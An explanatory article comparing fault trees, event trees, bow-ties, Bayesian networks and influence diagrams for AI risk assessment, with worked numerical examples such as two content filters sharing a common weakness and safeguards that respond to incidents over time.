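# Bayesian networks and influence diagrams as alternatives to fault trees in AI risk assessment

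## What fault trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams are

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted outcome back to the failures that can cause it. Engineers have used fault trees since the 1960s to study how missiles, reactors and aircraft fail, and AI risk assessors have adopted them. Bayesian networks and influence diagrams are other ways to represent the same kind of problem. A Bayesian network shows uncertain quantities and the direct dependencies between them. An influence diagram adds the choices available to a decision-maker and a measure of how good or bad the results would be.

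The choice between these diagrams matters somewhat in practice, because regulators have begun to ask AI developers for risk models without specifying what makes one good. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods from the makers of the most advanced models but does not define them. The paper reports no consensus on which type of diagram suits which class of AI risk.

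*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the modeller's work into scenario building and estimation. Scenario building lays out the steps that lead from a source of danger to an actual harm, and estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. In all the diagrams below, the shapes and lines can represent the scenario, and the numbers can give the estimate.

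### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with a single outcome, the top event, and works down through its causes to failures that need no further breaking down. These failures are called basic events, and the analyst assigns probabilities to them. Logic gates connect the events at different levels. An AND gate means the event above it happens only if all the events below it happen. An OR gate means any one of them is enough. The standard manual, the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), gives a power plant as an example: the site loses all its own direct-current power only if its two diesel generators and its battery all fail, so those three failures meet at an AND gate.

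Most of the skill in building a fault tree lies in going down one small step at a time. Suppose that a component D passes a signal to E, and that D itself needs a signal from B or from C. If the top event is "no signal to E", its immediate cause is "no output from D". This happens if D receives no signal, or if D receives one and fails to pass it on. The *Fault Tree Handbook* warns against writing "no input to D" directly under the top event, which would leave out the second possibility. "No input to D" then has its own AND gate, since it occurs only if neither B nor C sends a signal.

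Once each basic event has a probability, the arithmetic runs from the bottom up. If the inputs to a gate are independent, so that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another, then

- an AND gate multiplies: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- an OR gate multiplies the chances that nothing happens and subtracts from one: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

*Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, works through a small example. Three failures with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 feed an AND gate, which gives a probability of 0.012. An OR gate combines that result with a separate failure of probability 0.1, so the top event has a probability of 1 − 0.988 × 0.9, or about 0.111. Nearly all of the risk comes from the separate failure, because it can cause the top event on its own.

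A fault tree is useful even without numbers, because it yields the minimal cut sets. A cut set is any group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller group within it would also cause that event. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a computer with one bus (the wiring that links its parts) and three memory units, at least two of which must work. While the computer is in use, the failure of the bus alone is a minimal cut set, and so is the failure of any two memory units. The failure of all three memory units is a cut set but not a minimal one, because two failures are enough. Designers can find where the system is weakest by looking for cut sets with few events.

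Minimal cut sets also give a quick estimate of the total failure probability, which is the sum of their individual probabilities. If each memory unit fails with probability 0.1, the three possible pairs add up to 0.03. The true figure is 0.028, because the sum counts a triple failure three times. The estimate is close when failures are rare but can be far too high when they are common. For example, ten independent cut sets with probability 0.1 each add up to 1, when the true probability is about 0.65.

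According to the *Fault Tree Handbook*, a fault tree covers one top event and only the faults that the analyst finds credible, not every way the system might fail. It is primarily a qualitative model, to which the analyst may add numbers.

Engineers at Bell Labs developed fault tree analysis for a ballistic missile. It became prominent in nuclear safety with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Jackson and colleagues describe that study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

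### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree runs in the opposite direction from a fault tree. It starts with an initiating event, something that has already gone wrong, and branches forward according to whether each later safeguard works. Touzet and colleagues sketch one in which a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can devise highly convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, then on whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they don't, on whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. Each path ends in a different outcome, from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure. The probability of an outcome is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, each conditional on the branches before it.

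Analysts often use a fault tree to work out how likely a safeguard is to fail, then enter that probability at the safeguard's branch in the event tree.

A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree in one picture. The central event is in the middle, with the fault tree of its causes on the left, the event tree of its consequences on the right, and safeguards along the lines. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses the example of an AI model that gives somebody information on how to create dangerous bioweapons. The left side shows what could lead the model to do so and the controls meant to prevent it, while the right side shows the possible effects, such as somebody building and using the weapon. A bow-tie makes it easy to see whether a developer has put all its effort into one side.

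### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a set of tables. Each node of the graph is a variable, such as "the filter works" or "the attacker's skill", with a fixed list of two or more possible states. Arrows connect the nodes, and no route along the arrows may lead back to its starting point. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B.

Every node carries a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents simply has a prior probability. Together, the tables fix the probability of any complete state of affairs, by multiplication:

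P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". This formula is the factorisation of the joint probability, and everything else a network can compute follows from it.

A medical case from Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, shows it at work with three nodes in a row. A disease can bring about a pathological state in the body, and that state can produce a symptom:

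disease → pathological state → symptom

One patient in ten has the disease. Of those who have it, 80% develop the pathological state, compared with 15% of those who do not. Of patients in that state, 70% show the symptom, compared with 20% of the rest. The probability that a patient has the disease, the pathological state and the symptom is therefore 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.056.

The absence of an arrow from the disease to the symptom means that the two are related only through the pathological state. They are conditionally independent given that state, so once the physician knows whether the patient is in it, the symptom gives no further information about the disease. Before any examination, the probability of disease is 10%. It rises to about 19.5% if the physician sees only the symptom, and to 37.2% if she learns that the patient is in the pathological state. It then stays at 37.2% whether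 or not the patient also has the symptom.

The physician in this case reasons against the direction of the arrows, from symptom to disease. This is conditioning, which means finding how probable something is given that we have observed something else. Any node can supply the evidence, and any other can be the one in question. The tables usually follow the direction of cause because, according to Shenoy, people find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom than how often a symptom points to a disease. The network then calculates the second from the first.

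Missing arrows also keep the number of probabilities manageable. Fifty variables with two states each have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, more than a quadrillion, and nobody could assign a probability to each. If no variable has more than three parents, the network needs at most 400 probabilities. Each additional two-state parent doubles the size of a variable's table, so the total stays small only if variables have few parents.

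For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest a network in which the risk of a cyber attack depends jointly on the model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's vulnerability. They also consider the graph itself a strong assumption that is hard to validate fully.

### Influence diagrams

A Bayesian network describes what may happen, and an influence diagram extends it to help decide what to do about it. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), a reprint of the 1981 paper that introduced these diagrams, presents them as something a computer can process and people without technical training can read. An influence diagram has three types of node. Chance nodes, usually circles, are the uncertain variables of a Bayesian network. Decision nodes, usually rectangles, list the decision-maker's options. Value nodes, usually diamonds, assign a number, the utility, to each possible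 outcome.

What an arrow means depends on where it ends:

- Into a chance node, it means that the probabilities in that node's table depend on the node at the other end.
- Into a decision node, it means that the decision-maker will know the state of that other node when the time comes to choose.
- Into a value node, it means that the utility depends on that other node.

The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, or expected value. For each option a, and given the evidence e that the decision-maker has seen, one multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

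EU(a | e) = Σ P(x | a, e) × U(a, x)

In Shenoy's extension of the medical case, the physician sees only whether the patient has the symptom, and must decide whether to treat. Treating a patient who has both the disease and the pathological state has a utility of 10, not treating that patient 0, and not treating a healthy patient 10, with the other combinations in between. If the symptom is present, treatment has a slightly higher expected utility than no treatment (5.76 against 5.60), so she should treat. If it is absent, treatment has a much lower expected utility (4.42 against 8.98), so she should not. The solution to an influence diagram is thus a policy, which gives the best choice for each thing the decision-maker might observe.

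According to *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026), influence diagrams can also be used with objectives other than expected utility. One is conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, which may suit someone whose main worry is a rare disaster.

### Two filters

A small example shows how the three methods differ. An AI developer runs two filters, F and G, that screen user requests. A harmful request causes harm only if both filters miss it, and each filter misses 10% of harmful requests.

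In the fault tree for this example, an AND gate connects two basic events, "F misses" and "G misses", to the top event, "Harm". The only minimal cut set contains both misses. If the misses are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. Of 1,000 harmful requests, F would miss 100 and G would stop 90 of those, leaving 10 that cause harm.

That last step assumes that G catches nine in ten of the harmful requests that F misses, the same share as for harmful requests in general. The 10% figures alone do not establish this, and a common cause, meaning one condition that makes both filters fail together, would make it false.

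The corresponding Bayesian network has a node for each filter and a third for harm, with an arrow from each filter to harm and none between the filters. The table for harm contains only ones and zeros, because harm is certain if both filters miss and impossible otherwise. The probability of harm is again 1%.

This becomes an influence diagram when we add a decision node for whether to run G and a value node for the costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a harm costs 100 units and running G costs 5 units per harmful request. With F alone, the expected cost per harmful request is 0.10 × 100 = 10. With both filters, it is 0.01 × 100 + 5 = 6, so the developer should run G.

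### Four views on which diagram to use

Some analysts would replace fault trees with Bayesian networks, as Portinale and Bobbio (1999) argue for industrial control systems in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*. Others would keep the trees. A more ambitious idea is to map whole pathways to disaster in a single large diagram, as Barrett and Baum (2016) began to do for superintelligent AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Other analysts object mainly to using a single number for each probability. They would use an interval instead, which turns a Bayesian network into a credal network.

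The disagreement is partly about what offshore, chemical and maritime safety have gained from Bayesian networks, and what the first networks for AI-enabled cyber attacks have shown. It is also about how to fill in the probability tables, since it is unclear how far accident and incident databases can help. There are also doubts about whether a graph without cycles can represent feedback between attackers and defenders, and whether it can show what a safeguard does. The four camps also differ on how feasible it is to build large networks, keep them up to date and let auditors and regulators check them.

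## The case for networks: converting a fault tree and adding what it leaves out

An analyst can convert any fault tree into a Bayesian network by a mechanical procedure, and the network gives the same probability for the top event. Advocates of networks argue that the conversion keeps everything in the tree and lets the analyst add what a plain tree leaves out, such as a condition that weakens two safeguards at once or a component that works badly but has not failed.

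### Converting a fault tree

Portinale and Bobbio give the procedure, which amounts to five steps:

1. Create a node without parents for each basic event. If the same basic event appears in several places in the tree, create one node for all of them.
2. Create a node for each gate, to represent the event that the gate produces.
3. Draw arrows from the inputs of each gate to its output, following the lines of the tree.
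4. Give each basic event the probability it had in the tree.
5. Fill in the table of each gate with zeros and ones.

For a gate with two inputs, the tables look like this:

| Input 1 occurs | Input 2 occurs | Probability of output, AND gate | Probability of output, OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| yes | no | 0 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

Some trees also contain voting gates, whose output event occurs if at least k of their n inputs occur. A voting gate's table has a one in every row where at least k inputs occur. *Availability Analysis of Redundant and Replicated Cloud Services with Bayesian Networks* (2023) uses such tables for online services that run as several copies and need a minimum number of them to be up.

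The top event has the same probability in the network as in the tree because the gates' tables contain only zeros and ones, so the basic events fully determine whether it occurs. Its probability is therefore the total probability of all the combinations of basic events that lead to it. In the two-filter example, the AND gate's table gives harm a probability of one only when both filters miss, so the overall probability of harm stays at 1%.

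Repeated events need to be merged because a fault tree often isn't strictly a tree. As *Parametric Dependability Analysis through Probabilistic Horn Abduction* (2012) points out, one basic event can feed several gates. If the analyst treated each appearance as a separate component, the model would include spare parts that the system does not have.

*Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees* (Bobbio and Portinale, 2001) uses a computer with built-in redundancy as its running example. *Exposition and Comparison of Two Kinds of a Posteriori Analysis* (Rushdi and Al-Qwasmi, 2016) describes the same machine in detail. It has two halves connected by a bus, and it keeps running as long as the bus and at least one half work. Each half has a processor, a local memory and two disks that hold the same data. A third memory, shared by the two halves, serves either one if its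 local memory fails. A half fails if its processor fails, both its disks fail, or its local memory and the shared memory both fail.

The shared memory appears twice in the fault tree, once under each half, so the tree's eleven lowest-level entries become ten nodes. Each disk fails with probability 0.33, each processor with probability 0.0025 and the bus with probability 0.00001. Memory failures are so rare that they hardly affect the result. The calculation then runs as follows:

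- Both disks in one half fail with probability 0.33 × 0.33, or about 0.109.
- Adding the processor brings the probability that one half fails to about 0.111.
- Both halves fail with probability 0.111 × 0.111, or about 0.0123.
- The bus adds almost nothing, so the whole computer fails with probability 0.0123.

The memories are so reliable that modelling the shared unit as two separate units would make no noticeable difference to the result. But if the memories failed as often as the disks, this mistake would give a probability of failure of about 4.3% instead of about 6.2%.

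### Converting a bow-tie

Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2013), in *Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network*, extended the procedure to bow-ties. The fault tree on the left converts as above. Khakzad Rostami (2012), in *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches*, a doctoral thesis that contains a version of the paper, gives these rules for the event tree on the right:

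- Each safeguard becomes a node with two states, "works" and "fails".
- A single consequence node has one state for each outcome of the event tree, and a further state, "safe", for when the top event does not happen.
- An arrow runs from one safeguard to a later one only if the first changes how likely the second is to fail. The same test decides whether to draw an arrow from the top event to a safeguard.
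- Arrows run to the consequence node from the top event and from every safeguard that affects the outcome.

In the thesis's simplest case, the top event is a release of gasoline. If the gasoline ignites, it produces a pool fire, and if not, a vapour cloud. The consequence node has three states: pool fire, vapour cloud and safe. There is usually no arrow from the release to ignition, because sparks are as likely with a release as without one. However, escaping gasoline can generate static electricity, which makes ignition more likely, and an analyst who accounts for this should draw the arrow.

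Khakzad Rostami also converted a bow-tie for a fatal accident in Illinois in 2006, when vapour overflowed from a heated mixing tank and caught fire. The bow-tie includes three safeguards: measures against ignition, sprinklers and an alarm. The alarm's probability of failure is 0.0013 if a fire can trigger it, but 0.225 if only the concentration of vapour in the air can. The network represents this difference with an arrow from ignition to the alarm, and the bow-tie represents it with different numbers on different branches. The two diagrams gave the same probabilities for all eight accident outcomes.

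The conversion alone gains little. An event tree needs only the probability that a safeguard fails once the top event has happened, so an arrow from the top event to a safeguard matters mainly when evidence about that safeguard comes from times when the top event has not happened, such as routine tests. The larger gain is that a cause on the left of the bow-tie can also have an arrow to a safeguard on the right. For example, if a thief copies an AI model and runs it privately, the theft removes both the filters meant to prevent a dangerous answer and the developer's monitoring meant to limit the damage afterwards. In a network, one node for the theft can have arrows to both.

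### A common cause for the two filters

The network for the two filters has so far repeated the assumption that they miss requests independently. Suppose now that attackers disguise 10% of harmful requests with a new technique, T. Each filter misses 55% of the requests that use T and 5% of the rest. To include T, the analyst adds a node for it, with an arrow to each filter, and gives each filter a table with two rows.

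| | Share of harmful requests | F misses | G misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With T | 10% | 55% | 55% | 30.25% |
| Without T | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| All harmful requests | 100% | 10% | 10% | 3.25% |

Each filter still misses 10% of harmful requests overall, because 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.10. Someone who tested the filters separately would see no change. But the probability that both miss is now

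0.10 × 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0325

The risk of harm is 3.25%, more than three times the 1% we would get if F and G missed requests independently. Within each of the first two rows, the misses are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities. They are dependent in the last row because it mixes easy requests with hard ones. If F misses a request, it is more likely to be a hard one, and G will miss it 32.5% of the time, compared with 10% for harmful requests in general.

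The common cause can also change a decision. If a harm costs 100 units, as before, and the misses are independent, G reduces the expected cost of harm per request from 10 to 1, so it is worth running at any price below 9. With the common cause, G reduces the expected cost only to 3.25, so it is worth at most 6.75. If running G costs 8 units, the filter is worth running under the model that assumes independence but not under the model with T.

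The model with T needs five numbers, though, instead of two. The independent model uses one miss rate for each filter, while the model with T uses two for each filter plus the frequency of T. The figures here are invented, and a developer would have to test both filters on the same requests to get real ones. Fault-tree analysts have their own methods for handling common causes, which are part of the case for keeping trees.

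### Reasoning back from a failure

The same network can answer questions about what caused a failure. Before anything happens, the probability that a harmful request uses T is 10%. If F misses the request, it rises to 55%. If G then misses it too, Bayes' theorem gives

P(T | both miss) = (0.10 × 0.55 × 0.55) / 0.0325 ≈ 0.93

If G catches the request instead, the probability of T falls back to about 37%. A developer who finds that a harmful request got past both filters should therefore suspect a new technique and look for other requests like it. The model with independent filters represents the same event as two unrelated failures.

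For the redundant computer, a repairer can use the calculation to decide where to look. If the machine has failed, the probability that any particular disk has failed rises from 0.33 to 0.984. For a processor it rises ninefold, from 0.0025 to 0.0225, but the processor is still unlikely to have failed. In about 96% of machine failures, all four disks have failed.

Such results can overturn a ranking based on how often each part fails. Portinale and Bobbio analysed an industrial controller with three parallel channels, each with an input unit, a processor and an output unit. After 400,000 hours of operation, an input unit is more likely to have failed (10.6%) than an output unit (9.3%). But once we know that the whole controller has failed, the order reverses, to 17.2% for an input unit and 20.4% for an output unit. This is because each processor also receives copies of the signals from the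 other two channels, so the system can often work without one input unit. The output units have less redundancy of this kind.

Khakzad Rostami used the vapour accident to show two forms of updating. If investigators find a fire with moderate damage and few deaths, the most probable full explanation is that the pneumatic control unit, the thermometer and the fan belt all failed while the sprinklers and alarm worked. That explanation has a probability of only 0.244, so a repairer who relied on it alone would usually be wrong. He then updated the network with a made-up four-year accident record. The worst outcome, a fire with high damage and many deaths, never occurred in the record, but its estimated probability rose by four orders of magnitude because milder accidents showed that vapour overflowed much more often than the original estimates implied.

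Rushdi and Al-Qwasmi object that simple cases of diagnosis do not call for a network at all. Their method writes the top event as a formula in the basic events. To find how likely it is that component X caused a failure, they set X to "failed" in the formula, recalculate the top event and apply Bayes' theorem:

P(X failed | top event) = P(top event | X failed) × P(X failed) / P(top event)

They tried this on the redundant computer and obtained 0.0023 for a processor, about a tenth of the network's 0.0225. The discrepancy comes from the input, though they took it as a reason to prefer the simpler model. Their table lists the processor's original failure probability as 0.00025, and using 0.0025 in their formula gives 0.0225, matching the network. This agreement supports their main point, that a fault tree can yield the same diagnosis if the gates are fixed and the basic events are independent.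 With a network, however, the analyst does not need to derive a new formula for each question and can enter evidence about any node, including partial evidence such as "F missed it and we don't yet know about G".

### More than two states

A basic event in a standard fault tree either occurs or does not, but real safeguards often fail only partly. A filter may run on an out-of-date list of attacks, or let long requests through unchecked when traffic is heavy.

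To represent this, the analyst can add a node for the condition of filter F, with three states: working, degraded and off. Suppose that F is working for 90% of harmful requests, degraded for 8% and off for 2%, regardless of whether attackers use T. The node "F misses" now has two parents, and its table has six entries in place of two:

| Probability that F misses | F working | F degraded | F off |
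|---|---|---|---|
| Without T | 2% | 15% | 100% |
| With T | 52% | 77.5% | 100% |

These figures leave F's averages unchanged at 5% without T and 55% with it, so the overall risk of harm is still 3.25%. But the developer can now see that the risk is 2.95% when F is working, 4.9% when F is degraded and 10% when F is off. That could help an operator decide whether to keep a service open during maintenance.

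A standard fault tree would need separate basic events for "F degraded" and "F off", which cannot both be true. According to Portinale and Bobbio, the analyst must then add a non-standard gate to keep them from occurring together. Fault trees can, however, be extended to handle graded states. Caldarola (1980), in *Generalized Fault Tree Analysis Combined with State Analysis*, used a special kind of Boolean algebra to calculate the top event for components with more than two states. A network can handle such components with its existing mathematics, although its tables become larger.

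Graded states are also useful when one component can damage another. In a version of their controller, Portinale and Bobbio give each of the two power supplies three states: working, over-voltage and dead. A supply in over-voltage destroys a given processor with probability 2/3. If both supplies are in over-voltage, the processor must survive both, so it fails with probability 1 − 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.89. With only two states per supply, the model could not distinguish a supply that just stops from one that damages processors before it stops.

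### Large tables and noisy-OR

A node's table doubles in size with each two-state parent. If ten techniques might each help a request past a filter, the table for "the filter misses" needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, one for each combination. Nobody can carefully estimate 1,024 probabilities, and few of the combinations will appear in test data.

Noisy-OR is a rule that fills in such a table from one number for each cause. The number pᵢ is the probability that cause i, when present, is enough to produce the effect. One more number, the leak, is the probability that the effect occurs with none of the listed causes present. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it and the leak does too:

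P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

with a factor for each cause that is present. Ten causes and a leak make 11 numbers.

The tables for F and G with technique T fit this form. The leak is 0.05, because each filter misses 5% of requests without T. T has a p of about 0.526, which gives a miss rate of 1 − 0.95 × 0.474, or 55%. A second technique, U, with p = 0.30, would by itself raise the miss rate from 5% to 33.5%. For a request that uses both T and U, the rule gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.474 × 0.70, or 68.5%, so analysts don't have to estimate that figure separately.

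The saving depends on the assumption that each cause succeeds or fails independently, which often does not hold when people choose causes in order to combine them. Suppose T disguises the wording of a request, U spreads it over several messages, and the filter handles either trick fairly well but almost always fails when they are combined. The true miss rate for the combination might be 95%, but noisy-OR would still give 68.5%. Noisy-OR can also overestimate the miss rate, if two techniques together garble the request so badly that the filter blocks it as nonsense.

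An analyst who suspects such an interaction can write out the four combinations of T and U by hand and apply noisy-OR to the other eight techniques, which takes 12 numbers instead of 1,024 rows. This only works if somebody has noticed which causes interact, and testers who try each technique separately would never find out.

Portinale and Bobbio use noisy-OR to relax the gates of an existing tree. In their original model, the controller is certain to fail if both its power supplies are dead. They then suppose there is a third supply, shared with other systems and free 30% of the time. The probability that the controller fails when both regular supplies are dead drops from 1 to 0.7, which changes one entry in the model. They also give a matching rule, noisy-AND, for events that can occur even when some of their normal requirements are missing. For example, a power supply may be working while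 its wiring is broken.

They also suggest using a leak to account for common causes that the analyst has left out. A leak of 0.0001 raises the controller's 0.7 to 0.70003. This is a useful allowance for the unknown, but it does much less than a common-cause node. A leak on "harm" in the filter example could raise the total from 1% to 3.25%, but only if the analyst already knew how much to add. The two filters would still be independent in the model, so the developer could not infer from it that a double miss suggests a new technique.

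### What the advocates claim

In *Bayesian Belief Networks in Reliability*, a tutorial for engineers, Portinale makes a general case for networks. A reliability model has to handle uncertain quantities in a mathematically sound way, require as few numbers as possible and allow efficient calculation. He argues that these requirements have drawn attention away from fault trees and towards more flexible methods. In his view, networks let analysts represent more and ask more kinds of questions. Networks can also include uncertainty about the inputs. If an engineer thinks a failure rate may be 10% higher or lower than the handbook figure, the rate can have its own node, with a probability for each value.

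Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte make a similar argument for chemical plants in an earlier paper, *Safety analysis in process facilities*. They regard fault trees as severely limited by their static structure and their handling of uncertainty. They argue that networks suit safety analysis better because they show dependencies explicitly, allow probabilities to change with new evidence and cope with uncertainty. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) describes a network as a generalisation of a fault tree that replaces fixed AND and OR relationships with conditional probabilities.

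This last description is the easiest to defend, since the conversion procedure proves it. The claim that networks can do what trees cannot is harder to defend for any single feature, because Caldarola extended trees to graded states and Rushdi and Al-Qwasmi used a tree for diagnosis. The advantage of a network is that it combines all these features in one model with one method of calculation. An analyst can include a degraded filter, a shared weakness and a partial observation in the same diagram and still calculate a result. Feedback loops are an exception, because the arrows of a network may not form a cycle.

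Engineers can keep drawing fault trees even if they use a network for the calculations. *DBNet, a tool to convert Dynamic Fault Trees into Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Montani, Portinale and colleagues, 2005) describes software that converts an engineer's fault tree into a network. The trees include gates that depend on the order of failures, and the networks represent the system at successive moments. The developers prefer networks, but they kept the tree as the input because engineers already know fault trees and drawing the equivalent network by hand can be complicated. Their design suggests a practical approach in which analysts draft the model as a tree and make later additions in the network.

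Portinale and Bobbio accept that a network with probabilistic gates no longer has a definite list of minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of failures that guarantee the top event. If the loss of both power supplies brings the controller down only 70% of the time, for example, that pair no longer guarantees the top event. They propose using the network to find the most probable complete states of the system, given that it has failed. Even with deterministic gates, this can identify combinations of failures that a list of minimal cut sets omits. The failure of all three of the controller's processors is not a minimal cut set, because two failures are enough, but it is the 18th most probable explanation of a breakdown, ahead of most of the 59 sets on the list.

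## Feedback loops in a diagram that allows no cycles

An AI developer with weak safeguards is more likely to have an incident, and an incident tends to make the developer strengthen its safeguards. A graph of this relationship needs an arrow from safeguards to incidents and another one back. A Bayesian network cannot contain both, because no path along its arrows may return to the variable where it began. Analysts usually solve this by drawing each variable once for each month or other period, so that an incident in January affects the safeguards in February. The network can then represent feedback, but the analyst has to supply more numbers and decide how to divide up time.

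### Why a loop breaks the arithmetic

The ban on loops comes from the factorisation formula, which multiplies one entry from each node's table to get the probability of a complete state of affairs. Suppose that incidents occur 20% of the time under weak safeguards and 5% of the time under strong ones. Suppose also that safeguards are strong in 80% of cases with an incident and in 10% of cases without one. If we use these figures as the tables of a two-node network with arrows both ways, we get four products:

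| Safeguards | Incident | Product |
|---|---|---|
| strong | yes | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040 |
| weak | yes | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040 |
| strong | no | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| weak | no | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.720 |

There are no other possibilities, so the products should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.895. Rescaling them would not help, because the two tables contradict each other. If incidents are rarer among developers with strong safeguards, then strong safeguards must be rarer among developers with incidents than among the rest, but the second table makes them more common.

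*On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) shows that the probability tables of two mutually dependent variables may fit no probability distribution, exactly one, or infinitely many. For example, if X and Y each occur exactly when the other does, the probability that both occur can be anything from 0 to 1. But if each has a probability of 3/4 when the other is absent and 1/2 when it is present, only one distribution fits. An analyst therefore can't assume that a loop defines a single distribution.

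Feedback also makes it unsafe to infer independence from missing arrows. Pearl and Dechter claimed in 1996 that the standard test, d-separation, still worked in certain networks with feedback, but *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback* (Neal, 2011) gave a counterexample.

Some analysts remove a loop by deleting its weakest arrow, reversing an arrow, or merging the nodes. Baier and colleagues object that these repairs depend heavily on the application and can produce a distribution that does not fit the original tables. In the safeguards example, deleting the return arrow would leave a model in which developers never learn from incidents.

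### Unrolling the loop over time

A dynamic Bayesian network contains a copy of every variable for each time step. Arrows may run within a step or forwards to a later one, but never backwards, so they cannot form a cycle. In the standard version, which Scutari (2019), in *Bayesian Network Models for Incomplete and Dynamic Data*, sets out, each step depends only on the one before:

P(X₀, X₁, …, X_T) = P(X₀) × P(X₁ | X₀) × … × P(X_T | X_T₋₁)

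Here Xₜ stands for all the variables at step t. *Learning the Structure of Dynamic Probabilistic Networks* (2013) explains that the analyst specifies one network for the start and another for the transition from one step to the next, then "unrolls" the second for as many steps as needed. The network is called "dynamic" because the system it models changes over time, though the network's own rules usually stay the same.

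A variable can also depend on its own past. In *Deriving a Stationary Dynamic Bayesian Network from a Logic Program*, for example, whether someone has AIDS now depends on whether they had it earlier and on their contact with infected people.

For the developer, let each step be a month. The probability of an incident is 20% in a month with weak safeguards and 5% in a month with strong ones, as before. The safeguards in the following month depend on both the current safeguards and whether there was an incident:

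| Safeguards this month | Incident this month | Probability of strong safeguards next month |
|---|---|---|
| weak | yes | 0.8 |
| weak | no | 0.1 |
| strong | yes | 1 |
| strong | no | 0.8 |

The last row allows for safeguards that decay when nothing goes wrong, perhaps because the developer moves staff to other work.

Weak safeguards become strong by the next month with probability 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.24. Strong safeguards stay strong with probability 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.81. If p is the probability that safeguards are strong this month, the probability for next month is therefore 0.24 × (1 − p) + 0.81 × p. A developer that starts with weak safeguards has these prospects:

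| Month | Safeguards strong | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 24% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 37.7% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 45.5% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 12.5% |
| Long run | 55.8% | 11.6% |

If a developer starts with strong safeguards, the monthly incident probability rises toward the same long-run figure from below, at 5%, 7.9% and 9.5% in the first three months. The gap from the long-run figure shrinks by 43% each month, so the starting point matters less over time.

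The developer that starts with weak safeguards can expect about 1.6 incidents in the first year. A static network would give 2.4 with safeguards fixed as weak and 0.6 with them fixed as strong.

Unrolling also removes the contradiction between the two tables, because they now refer to different months. Suppose the process has reached a steady state and an outsider who cannot see the safeguards hears of an incident. The probability that the safeguards were weak that month is 76%. But the developer will probably respond, so the risk of an incident the next month is only 7.3%, compared with 12.2% after a month without an incident. A static network could represent only the first inference.

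The analyst still has to decide where in the loop to put the delay, and Baier and colleagues show that this choice can change the long-run result. In the example, safeguards affect incidents in the same month, and the long-run probability of an incident is 11.6%. If safeguards took effect a month later, it would be slightly higher, at 11.9%. A loop may also have no natural delay. Baier and colleagues imagine combining one study of how many fever patients have Covid-19 with another of how many Covid-19 patients have fever. If the studies did not record which came first, an invented order could give spurious results.

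### What unrolling costs

A static network for safeguards and incidents needs three numbers: the probability that safeguards are strong, the probability of an incident if they are strong, and the probability of an incident if they are weak. The dynamic version needs seven because it adds four transition probabilities. In larger models, every variable that depends on its own previous state gains another parent, which makes its probability table larger. Estimating the extra rows requires records of the same developers over time, which a one-off survey would not provide.

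The length of the step is another difficulty because, as Scutari points out, the whole network has to use the same one, even if some variables change by the hour and others by the year. The model reduces everything that happens within a step to a single summary, which *Learning Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (2012) warns can be a very poor approximation for variables that change faster than the step. In the monthly model, a developer that repairs its safeguards ten days after an incident would stay exposed until the month ended. Switching to weekly steps would mean estimating all the numbers again.

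*Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (Nodelman, Shelton and Koller, 2013) avoids time steps. Its networks give each variable a rate of change that depends on the current state of its parents. In one example, a hungry person who is not eating will start to eat after half an hour on average. Eating fills the stomach, and a full stomach reduces hunger, which completes a loop. The networks can contain such loops because each arrow affects how quickly a variable changes, and no two variables change at the same instant. Computation is harder with this approach, so the paper offers an approximate method.

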